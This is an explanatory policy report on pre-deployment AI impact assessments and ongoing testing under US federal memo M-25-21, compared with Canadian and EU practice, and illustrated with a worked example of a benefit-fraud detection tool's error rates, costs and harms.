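# Pre-deployment impact reviews and ongoing testing of AI, from US federal guidance to company practice

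## The federal rules and the words they use

An organisation carries out an AI impact review before it lets an AI system influence decisions that matter to people. Staff write an impact assessment that sets out the system's purpose, its data, its likely effects and costs, and its safeguards. A reviewer who did not help build the system then records concerns and gaps, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Ongoing testing after deployment uses repeated tests and human checks to catch changes in the system, its data or the way people use it.

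US federal agencies must review the impact of their most consequential uses of AI before deployment and keep testing them afterward. The current rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21. They do not apply to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Whether the same reviews and tests would suit those companies depends largely on exactly what the federal rules govern.

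### Why the rules bind agencies and not companies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the Executive Office of the President. It prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management. It issues many of its instructions as numbered memoranda to agency heads, which work roughly like directives from a company's headquarters to its division managers.

For AI, the directive also has a statute behind it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and to update it at least every two years for a decade. Each agency then has 180 days to publish either a plan for complying or a written determination that it does not use AI and does not expect to. Some memorandum of this kind will therefore exist whichever party holds the White House, though each administration can choose much of its content.

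OMB states in a footnote to M-25-21 that the memorandum covers only what agencies themselves do with AI and gives members of the public no rights or duties. A person who loses a benefit after an agency skipped its impact assessment therefore seems to have no claim under the memorandum, though they may have one under other laws. Agencies answer to OMB, which collects their compliance plans, yearly inventories of AI use cases, and reports on waivers (written decisions that a safeguard need not apply). Independent regulatory agencies have the same duties, which they did not have under the executive order on trustworthy AI that preceded both memoranda.

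OMB's memorandum does not apply to a company that screens its own job applicants with AI, or to agencies' work regulating other people's AI. The rules affect companies when they sell AI to the government, because the memorandum covers AI that agencies acquire as well as AI that they build, and an agency cannot describe the data behind a purchased tool without asking the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, that firms wanting federal contracts will have to develop products that fit the government's rules. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, has since added AI-specific contract rules that took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition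 rules*.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

The first government-wide rules of this kind came from the Biden administration. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft in November 2023 and took public comments. It issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024. President Trump signed a new executive order on AI on 23 January 2025, and on 3 April OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21.

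The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* that month that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration", away from risk aversion and towards faster adoption. The IAPP saw much more continuity, and the two texts support that view on review requirements. Both require each agency to have a chief AI officer, complete an impact assessment before deployment, use a reviewer from outside the development team, and stop any covered use that does not comply. OMB also kept the test for granting a waiver word for word.

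The main structural change is the merger of two categories that M-24-10 kept separate. Under that memorandum, an agency had to assess each use of AI against both. A use was "rights-impacting" if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity that had a significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if the output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The distinction mattered because rights-impacting AI carried six extra duties. Some uses fell into both categories. The same entry on medical devices, diagnosis and health insurance appears in both of the memorandum's lists of examples.

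M-25-21 has one category, high-impact AI, defined by the same "principal basis" test and a combined list of interests. Anex-Ries expected agencies to find this significantly easier because they make only one determination. However, the new definition omits climate and the environment, which M-24-10 named among the interests to protect.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
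| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Purposes presumed to be covered | Two lists of 14 | One list of 15 |
| Minimum practices | Nine for all covered AI, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 365 days after issue, or 3 April 2026 |
| Human review after deployment | At least once a year and after significant modifications | Periodic, where feasible, with no fixed interval |
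| Weighing of benefits and risks | Agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | No such comparison; agencies must stop if proper mitigation is impossible |
| Signature accepting the risk | Not among the required contents of the assessment | Required |
| Lowest grade for a chief AI officer at a smaller agency | GS-15 on the civil service pay scale | GS-14 |

M-24-10 required an independent office to determine that a system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, an independent reviewer identifies concerns and gaps and passes them to an individual, who must now sign to accept the risk. OMB wants that individual to be at the lowest appropriate level of the agency. The chief AI officer's job has also changed: the White House now describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", although they remain responsible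 for overseeing compliance.

M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that month on how to apply the high-impact category to hiring. No amendment or replacement has appeared in news coverage up to October 2026.

### The seven minimum practices

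For each high-impact use case, an agency must do the following:

1. **Pre-deployment testing:** test the AI before use and prepare plans for reducing its risks, with expected real-world outcomes in view.
2. **Impact assessment:** complete a written assessment before deployment and update it over the life of the system.
3. **Ongoing monitoring:** keep testing the deployed AI, with periodic human review, to find adverse effects and unforeseen changes.
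4. **Human training:** train operators to interpret the output, act on it and manage its risks.
5. **Human oversight:** keep people able to intervene and accountable for the result, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies or appeals:** give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. **Feedback:** let end users and the public comment on the use case, where appropriate, and take account of what they write.

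Much of the drop from fifteen practices to seven comes from consolidation. Independent evaluation was a separate practice in M-24-10 and is now part of the impact assessment. Periodic risk review and the duty to mitigate new risks are now part of ongoing monitoring. Appeals, which used to apply only to rights-impacting AI, now cover every high-impact use, including those that an agency would once have classed as affecting only safety.

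Other duties did disappear. Agencies no longer have to notify people when AI contributes to an adverse decision about them, offer a way to opt out in favour of a human, or tell people when a service they use relies on AI. They also no longer have to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups or reduce harmful ones. Their assessments must still describe any data about legally protected classes and any planned measures against unlawful discrimination, but this is a narrower task. An option to submit feedback has replaced consultation with affected communities.

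The loss of notice weakens the appeals that remain. Someone who receives a refusal letter may well appeal, but if they do not know that a model influenced the decision, they have little reason to question the model, and the agency may learn less about its errors.

### What lies outside the memorandum

M-25-21, like M-24-10, does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. For that AI, OMB points to separate policies, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026, President Trump issued a further memorandum pressing national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven practices, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department must follow them for AI outside national security systems, but it does not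 have to list its individual use cases in an inventory.

The rules also exclude basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for the agency's use. They cover a team building a fraud detector for the agency's own claims office, but not a government scientist studying how neural networks learn. The definition of "agency" leaves out government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do national defence research.

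Two narrower exclusions concern the government's dealings with other people's AI. The rules don't apply when an agency examines a product because its provider is the target of an enforcement action, but they would apply if the agency used the same product to investigate someone else. They also don't apply to developing metrics and test methods for the public or the government as a whole. The federal review procedure therefore mostly excludes the work most like a frontier company's own evaluations, which is measuring what a general model can do before anyone has settled on a use for it.

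### Model, system and use case

In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Technology companies signed a separate accord at the same time, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order covers communications and other non-statutory documents, leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged and does not require anyone to rewrite existing documents. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department has extended the new term to emails, websites and official titles. Elsewhere "superintelligence"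 usually means a system far beyond human ability, but in federal documents the term may now refer to ordinary AI tools, such as one that sorts mail.

The distinctions between a model, a system and a use case matter more for a review. According to a White House fact sheet of April 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help clinicians identify and analyse pulmonary nodules, small growths in the lung, during lung cancer screening. In a tool of this sort, the model takes a scan and produces marked locations or scores. The clinician works with the system, which is the model plus the software that loads the scan, displays the marks and stores the result. The use case is flagging nodules in veterans' screening exams. If the department also used the software to decide which patients move up a waiting list for surgery, the model and the system would stay the same, but there would be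 a second use case, with different people at risk from different mistakes.

In M-25-21, OMB defines a model much as above, as a component of an information system that produces outputs from inputs. It takes its definition of "AI system" from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. OMB does not define "use case", although nearly every duty in the memorandum applies to one. In practice the term means one use of AI for one purpose in one setting, and agencies have some freedom in where they draw the boundary. OMB encourages them to streamline approvals for use cases with closely related settings and substantially similar risks. This avoids duplicated work, but an agency that draws the boundary too widely could approve a risky use on the basis of a safer one.

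Testing and impact assessment are likewise separate practices with different purposes. Testing measures how a system behaves. Testers would run the nodule tool on scans with known diagnoses, then count the nodules it missed and the times it flagged healthy tissue. An agency without access to the model or its data must test it another way, such as by querying the service and recording the outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back.

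Assessing impact means judging how that behaviour affects people. A missed nodule can delay a diagnosis, and a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy. Either error may matter much more if radiologists have come to trust the tool than if they read every scan carefully. An error rate alone can't determine whether the use is acceptable, because that also depends on how well the clinic did without the tool and which patients its errors affect. A vendor can supply test results, but it will seldom know enough about the clinic, its patients and how staff respond to a flag to make that judgement for the agency.

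## What a review before deployment should assess

The agency has to make that judgement itself, in writing. The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 requires every impact assessment to cover seven elements: the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data and the capability of its model, its potential impacts, a schedule for reassessment, its costs, an independent reviewer's comments, and a signature accepting the risk. The memo sets no minimum length, scoring method or pass mark for any of them, so an agency can complete all seven and still learn very little.

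### A fraud tool and its base rate

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year and is considering a tool that flags possible fraud. One percent of the claims are fraudulent. The tool catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
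| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15 percent. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Here p is the base rate (the share of all claims that are fraudulent), c is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool catches, and w is the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags. The result is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. It is low because there are so many more honest claims that 5 percent of them is a larger number than 90 percent of the fraudulent ones.

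A flag raises the probability of fraud from 1 percent to 15 percent, but that is poor grounds for treating anyone as a fraudster. The problem doesn't show in the tool's overall accuracy. The tool classifies 94,950 claims correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

Examiners have to check the flags. If each check takes two hours, the agency needs 11,700 hours of work a year, or six and a half examiners at 1,800 hours each. They will spend about 85 percent of that time on honest claims. With only three examiners, the agency could clear 2,700 flags a year, leaving 3,150 waiting at the end of the first year. A claim flagged at that point would wait about fourteen months.

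The harm from the wait depends on whether the agency pays people while it checks their claims. If it does, an honest claimant may face nothing worse than a request for documents, but the agency will have to recover the money it paid on fraudulent claims. If it withholds payment, 4,950 honest people wait for money they may need for rent.

Examiners also make mistakes. Suppose they confirm all 900 frauds and clear 90 percent of the honest claims in the pile. They still refuse 495 honest claims, more than a third of the 1,395 refusals. If one in five of those claimants appeals, the appeals office receives 99 well-founded appeals, and the agency may never learn of the other 396 mistakes.

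OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact, so an agency that holds payments because of an AI system's flag would almost certainly have to complete the assessment.

### Purpose, benefit and the comparison with existing work

Under the purpose element, the agency must explain what the AI is for and how much better it is than what staff do now. OMB asks for specific metrics or qualitative analysis of factors such as costs and customer experience, "as compared to existing agency processes".

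Suppose the three examiners currently work from tips and referrals by colleagues, checking 2,000 claims a year and finding 400 frauds. If the tool replaces the referrals and the agency hires enough people to check every flag, they will find 900. The tool's benefit is the extra 500 frauds. To find them, examiners must check 3,850 more claims, of which 3,350 are honest. This puts nearly seven more honest people under suspicion for each additional fraud found.

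Without new examiners, the benefit almost disappears. Three people checking 2,700 flags in the order they arrive will find about 415 frauds, compared with 400 now. An assessment that credited the tool with 900 frauds would greatly overstate its benefit, even if all the vendor's figures were correct.

The comparison can also favour the AI. A tool that was wrong 85 percent of the time could still be a large improvement if referrals had mostly come from neighbours with grudges, or if examiners had picked claims by surname.

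Not using AI is a separate comparison, and OMB includes it under potential impacts. In this example, keeping the present process means missing 600 frauds a year. But the agency could also change the process without AI, such as by hiring two examiners or rewriting a claim-form question that confuses honest people into giving wrong answers. A team that compares its tool only with the present process may never consider these options.

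Canada's government asks its departments about this in more detail. The questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) cover current performance targets, actual performance against them, the change the department expects, and whether it considered non-automated processes. Another question is about the consequence of not deploying the system. All the specific answers are bad outcomes, such as excessive costs or lower service quality, so a team that expects little harm from not deploying has to choose "Other". An option for "very little" would make the question more useful.

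An answer like "the tool will modernise fraud detection and strengthen program integrity" is empty because it has no baseline and no result could contradict it. OMB's allowance for qualitative analysis is reasonable where benefits are hard to count, but it makes vague answers like this easier to justify.

### Data and model capability

Next, the agency must show that the data suits the purpose and that the model can do the job. OMB asks for a summary of the data used to design, train, test and operate the AI, an explanation of how that data was collected and prepared, and a description of any information in it about legally protected classes.

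For the fraud tool, a review should mainly check whether the test claims resemble the agency's own. Fraud examples are scarce, so a vendor might test on 1,000 fraudulent claims and 1,000 honest ones. With the same catch and error rates, the tool would flag 900 of the fraudulent claims and 50 of the honest ones, and the vendor could truthfully report that 95 percent of the tool's flags were right. At the agency, only 15 percent would be right, because 1 percent of claims there are fraudulent, compared with 50 percent in the test.

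The agency may not know its base rate either. If fraud is half as common as it thinks, only about 8 percent of flags will be right, while nearly half will be right if 5 percent of claims are fraudulent. Staff can also label a claim as fraudulent only if someone investigated it, so a system that "catches 90 percent of fraud" may catch only 90 percent of the kinds of fraud that investigators already knew how to find.

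An overall error rate can also hide which people are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose that a fifth of honest claimants have moved house several times in two years, and that the tool wrongly flags 13 percent of them but only 3 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is still 5 percent, but the frequent movers receive 52 percent of the wrongful flags. If they are disproportionately disabled people or members of one ethnic group, address history is acting as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The Canadian questionnaire includes a question about such proxies. OMB requires only a description of the protected-class information in the data, so there may be nothing to describe if the dataset has no column for disability.

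The agency could get good evidence by running the tool on its own incoming claims for a few months without acting on the flags. Examiners would then check a sample of flagged and unflagged claims. Checking the unflagged ones takes a lot of work, since a random thousand of them would contain about one fraudulent claim, but the agency can't otherwise estimate how much fraud the tool misses. A reviewer can't learn how often the tool flags valid claims or misses fraudulent ones from a vendor's statement that it used "a large, high-quality dataset."

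### Potential impacts

For the third element, OMB asks agencies to assess how the AI could affect the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, as well as the effects "of using or not using AI". It also asks them to describe how they plan to mitigate the negative impacts they anticipate, such as unlawful discrimination.

This wording is narrower than OMB's own definition of high-impact AI, which includes effects on health, safety and access to government services. A late benefit payment, for example, is mainly an economic harm. The general phrase about the effects of using AI covers it, but a team working through the three named interests could overlook it.

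*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "what-if" analysis that divides a general deployment scenario into more specific ones. The paper addresses European law, but the method works well here. For example, "the agency uses AI against fraud" is too general to assess. A fraud flag might lead to a phone call, a withheld payment or a criminal referral, or the agency might pass it to another agency that runs a housing programme. The model's error rate is the same in each scenario, but the harm from an error ranges from a few minutes on the phone to the loss of a home.

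Working through the scenarios also reveals ways to reduce the harm. The agency could keep paying until an examiner finds a specific reason to stop, or raise the score at which the tool flags a claim. Suppose that at a stricter setting the tool catches 70 percent of fraud and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest claims. It flags 700 frauds and 990 honest claims, so 41 percent of flags are right. The checks take 3,380 hours, which three examiners can manage. Compared with the original setting, the tool flags 200 fewer frauds and 3,960 fewer honest claims. Even so, the agency will find more fraud than before with the staff it actually has.

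OMB says elsewhere in the memorandum that risks count whether or not there is human oversight. This rules out what is probably the most tempting empty answer, that the AI has no adverse impact because a human makes the final decision. In the example, human examiners made all 495 wrongful refusals.

### Costs, reassessment, review and signature

OMB requires a summary of direct costs and any expected savings. Suppose that the average fraudulent claim costs $5,000, an examiner costs $60 an hour and the tool's licence costs $600,000 a year. At the original setting, with enough examiners, catching the 500 additional frauds saves $2.5 million. The extra checks cost $462,000, so direct costs total about $1.06 million and the net gain is roughly $1.4 million. Counting all 900 frauds would overstate the savings at $4.5 million, and listing only the licence would leave out nearly half the direct costs.

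Even the correct calculation excludes honest claimants' overdraft fees and late rent, because the agency doesn't pay for them and they aren't direct costs in OMB's sense. The review has to list them under potential impacts, or the person accepting the risk will see a clear financial gain but not the harm to claimants.

The reassessment element covers when the review will be out of date and what the agency will do then. OMB wants a schedule of periodic reassessments, requirements for reassessing after a significant modification, and the tests each reassessment will involve. For the fraud tool, a useful plan would give a date and triggers, such as a new version of the model, a redesigned claim form, or examiners confirming fewer than 12 percent of flags. A plan that reads "annually or as needed" has no test or trigger. OMB also says that updates should use "target variables that anticipate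 real-world outcomes", so the agency should track how many honest people it pays late as well as how many claims the tool flags.

The independent reviewer, who must come from within the agency, looks for what the project team missed. A good reviewer of the fraud tool would redo the base-rate calculation with the agency's own figures, ask where the six and a half examiners will come from, and record the team's replies. The comments go to the person accepting the risk, but OMB doesn't require the team to answer them. A reviewer could therefore meet the requirement by writing "Reviewed, no concerns", without showing what they checked. Canada's rules on conflicts of interest are broader. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists an institutional affiliation as a possible conflict, alongside involvement in the system's design.

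The review should end with a signature that establishes who accepted which risk and what they knew at the time. OMB asks only for a signature, so an official could sign a cover sheet without reading the rest. The signature would show much more if it appeared beneath a statement such as "I accept that this tool will flag about 4,950 honest claims a year and that we expect to refuse about 495 of them wrongly." An official who had to sign that statement would probably ask about the stricter setting.

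Very little of this reaches the public. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments. Instead, they publish an inventory of their AI use cases, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out its fields. Multiple-choice questions cover whether the agency has completed an impact assessment and whether someone has conducted an independent review. Only the potential impacts, and how the agency identified them, get a free-text answer. These risk questions apply to fully deployed high-impact uses, so the public can't use them to examine a tool that is still awaiting approval. OMB forbids agencies to withhold entries to avoid embarrassment, but the agency with the stricter setting and the agency with the fourteen-month queue could both truthfully report that they had completed an assessment and had an independent review.

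### Privacy assessments, system cards and safety cases

Other documents cover some of the same ground, and an agency may be tempted to use one of them as a substitute.

The closest existing review is the privacy impact assessment, which agencies write under the E-Government Act of 2002. It covers what personal information the agency collects and why, who receives it, and how the agency protects it. The agency could have every right to use the fraud tool's data, encrypt it and share it with no one, and still wrongly flag 4,950 people. OMB tells agencies to refer to the privacy assessment where relevant, which saves repetition, but the impact assessment must also cover how the tool's output affects people.

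A system card is an AI company's report on its own tests of a model, usually published at release. Suppose the fraud tool uses a commercial language model to read claimants' letters. The model's system card might include results on accuracy, security and dangerous capabilities, which would be useful evidence for the data and capability element. But those results can't show how many of the tool's flags will be right at this agency, because that depends on the agency's own base rate and threshold.

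A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. For the fraud tool, the main claim might be "no honest claimant waits more than ten working days for payment". The smaller claims would be that examiners reach each flag within five days and decide within another five. The first of these is false, because about 112 flags arrive each week and three examiners can clear only 52.

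An agency can complete all seven elements without making that comparison. It can list the number of flags under capability and the number of examiners under costs without relating the two. Safety cases take more effort, and a team can write a persuasive one around a badly chosen claim. But for a use that could do serious harm, a one-page argument linking the evidence to the decision to accept the risk would fix much of the weakness in the federal format.

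### The Canadian and European questions

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make administrative decisions or to help officers make them. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the final results.

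In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for some credit and insurance decisions. It excludes critical infrastructure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six things for the deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, to describe:

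- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

Ferrigno and colleagues call the provision on specific risks of harm the crucial part of Article 27. They also mention environmental considerations and six weeks for interested bodies to comment, but neither appears in the enacted article.

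| | M-25-21 | Canada's questionnaire | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the existing process | Required | Several questions | Not listed |
| Costs and savings | Required | Only as reasons for automating | Not listed |
| People whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks | Not named | One question | Only as a risk of harm |
| Groups most at risk | Only through protected-class data and discrimination | Several questions | Required |
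| Duration and reversibility of harm | Not named | Two questions | Not named |
| Deliberate exploitation of the system | Not among the seven elements | One question | Not named |
| Form of the result | Signed document | Score and one of four impact levels | Completed template |
| Who receives it | The official accepting the risk; OMB on request | The public | A market surveillance authority |

For the fraud tool, each set of questions would uncover something that the others might miss. Canada's question about people "wrongfully included or overlooked" would identify the 4,950 wrongly included and the 100 overlooked. Article 27 would require the agency to identify the frequent movers as a group and explain how they can complain. Only M-25-21 requires a calculation of costs and savings, though both it and Canada's questions include the comparison that reduces 900 frauds to 500. A European agency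 could complete all six points of Article 27 without mentioning whether the tool finds more fraud than its staff already do.

Canada's scoring is appealing because answers that raise the impact level bring stricter requirements, but the arithmetic is less convincing. The maximum raw score is 169, including up to 55 points from questions about data and 52 from questions about impact. If the mitigation score reaches 80 percent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw score. A project with 90 points would then fall to 76.5 and drop from Level III (high impact) to Level II (moderate impact). Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment with a raw score of 54 and a current score of 46, which matches a 15 percent deduction, but that project ended at Level II.

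Another rule requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions it rewards ignorance, because a team that has never looked into how long the harm might last will score better than one that has found out it lasts for years.

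Adding points can also hide a grave effect on a few people among mild answers elsewhere. A method for EU-funded researchers avoids this, and comes from *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note that is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. The method suits the fraud tool because most wrongly flagged people suffer a nuisance, but a few could lose their homes.

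Open questions demand more skill from the people answering them. *Assessing high risk AI fundamental rights risks* (2025), from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, reports that many who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. That is a good argument for Canada's detailed prompts, and it probably applies to US agencies too, since OMB's elements are about as open as the European ones.

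The European Commission has also drafted a questionnaire. Its notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, opened the draft to comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers must comply with Article 27 from 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works in practice. An amendment the European Union adopted this year lets deployers refer to, or copy from, their data protection assessments. This should save work, but the risk, as in the United States, is that a team will treat the privacy document as the whole answer.

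### What the seven elements leave out

Near the end of M-25-21, OMB lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" among the factors that can create or worsen risk, along with outputs that make it easier for people to cause harm intentionally. Neither appears in the seven elements. That omission is hard to defend in a review of a fraud tool, because some of the people whose claims the tool examines are trying to beat it. If they learn to avoid whatever triggers a flag and the catch rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, the tool will still flag 4,950 honest people while catching 300 fewer frauds. Ongoing monitoring may detect the change later, but the agency should expect it before paying for the tool, and one question like Canada's would be enough to raise the issue.

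Reviews of most internal tools can reasonably leave out the risk that outsiders will misuse the AI for their own ends, though this omission is less reasonable for a public chatbot. Claimants never operate the fraud tool, for example, so they can't use it to write malware or plan an attack, and a long analysis of those dangers would waste the agency's time. The wider problem of general-purpose models with unknown uses is mainly the responsibility of the companies that build them.

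Every assessment should cover how long a system's effects would last and whether they could be reversed. A wrongful flag may delay a payment by two weeks or lead to an eviction, and the agency can fully correct only the delay. Canada covers this with two multiple-choice questions, so the effort involved doesn't justify leaving it out.

Omitting the environment and effects on staff, both of which Canada includes, is easier to justify. A model that scores 100,000 forms a year uses little energy. But Canada also asks about the environmental effects of the decision, and an AI that helps decide on waste permits could do far more damage through its decisions than through its electricity use. OMB's separate rules on operator training partly cover effects on staff, but the number of examiners matters enough to the fraud tool that a sensible agency would include it without being asked.

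Effects that build up across systems are the hardest omission to repair. Reviews under OMB's guidance cover one use case at a time, and each may look acceptable alone. For example, five benefit programmes might use similar fraud tools that each wrongly flag 5 percent of honest claimants. If the errors are independent, an honest claimant enrolled in all five has about a 23 percent chance of at least one wrongful flag. If the tools share a vendor and the same data, the errors may instead fall on the same people. In the extreme case, only 5 percent are wrongly flagged, but all five programmes flag them at once, and they could lose food, housing and medical support in the same month.

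A single programme office can't see which other programmes serve the same people with the same vendor's tool, and it shouldn't have to guess. Its own assessment can defensibly leave out this overlap, but someone in government should still check for it. Chief AI officers already track their agencies' high-impact uses centrally, and OMB collects inventories from most of the government. Together they have much of the information needed to find these programmes, but M-25-21 doesn't require either of them to look.

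## Which uses must be reviewed, and who can exempt them

An agency must complete the seven elements and follow the other minimum practices only if it classifies an AI use as high-impact. The agency makes that classification itself and has several ways to change or avoid it.

### The principal basis test

In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget sets two conditions for high-impact AI. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these interests:

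- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

OMB doesn't define "principal basis", but it writes "a principal basis" rather than "the", which suggests that an output can qualify even if the decision also depends on something else, such as an interview. Human oversight doesn't determine whether an output qualifies. In a footnote, OMB says that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. For example, software that books rooms for disability hearings is part of the benefits process, but its output isn't a basis for granting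 or refusing a claim.

OMB also lists 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, robots that could seriously injure people, benefit decisions, federal hiring, risk assessments of foreign nationals, and police uses such as identifying suspects or tracking vehicles. A use that isn't on the list can still meet the definition.

The presumption is weaker than it sounds because OMB applies it to AI in these categories that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, an agency must settle the hardest question, whether its AI meets that test, before the presumption applies. An agency that decides its AI does not meet the test might conclude that it need not explain why to anyone. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) interprets the rule more usefully in its August hiring memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal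 Hiring Process* (2026). Under OPM's reading, an agency must treat any use in a listed category as high-impact unless it documents facts that show otherwise.

### A summary that an official reads before deciding

Suppose a federal hiring office uses an AI tool to summarise each job application against the minimum qualifications, and an official reads the summary before deciding who goes forward. In OPM's view, the summary generally isn't a principal basis for the decision if the official independently reviews the underlying record and justifies the decision from it. OPM calls its test "functional, not formal", so a human signature isn't enough. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

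This is a good test, but an office will struggle to pass it while saving much time. If a full application takes six minutes to read, 400 of them take 40 hours. An office that expects to finish in ten hours with the summaries is allowing 90 seconds per applicant. OPM expects the official to rely on the entire package, but few people can read one in 90 seconds, so the official will mostly be deciding from the summary, regardless of the office's written procedure.

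The exemption is most credible when the AI helps an official read the file rather than reading it for them. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, gives the example of AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who still considers the whole package.

OPM is less convincing on AI that scores or ranks candidates. It says the AI's output is typically not a principal basis for the decision if each score traces back to an adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and an official can review, even "in summary form", how the tool reached it. Suppose the tool ranks 400 applicants and the office interviews the top ten. The official could confirm that every score follows the plan, but the person in eleventh place still missed an interview because of the ranking. OPM's test mainly checks whether the decision was justified, so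 it can overlook the AI's role in causing it. The official could assess all 400 applications afresh, but then the office would have little need for the ranking.

Starr defends the memo by arguing that agencies had been "overly cautious". An employee who tries AI risks accusations of misuse while other people get the benefits, and federal hiring takes 87 days on average. The policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that AI could summarise and recommend candidates, which obviously affects who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices. His objection seems right for large applicant pools. OPM itself reminds agencies that a high-impact label doesn't prohibit them from adopting a tool, so an office that accepts the label only loses some time.

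OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the views in it aren't official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Even when agencies decide that a hiring tool isn't high-impact, they must still verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly and that disabled applicants can use the process.

### An office assistant and a face-matching app

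The Department of Energy listed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then reclassified both as not high-impact in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The new classification is probably correct for ordinary office work, since an email draft is rarely a principal basis for a significant decision. But someone could ask the same assistant to summarise a safety inspection or an asylum file, which would be a separate use case and would count as high-impact.

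An agency's inventory may not show which uses of an AI assistant are high-impact, because OMB lets agencies report common uses collectively, including first drafts, computer code and summaries of lengthy reports. Agencies must still list any high-impact use separately, but they can do that only if they know what their staff are summarising. A sensible agency would classify the assistant as not high-impact, write down which decisions staff may not use it for, and check a sample of its logs.

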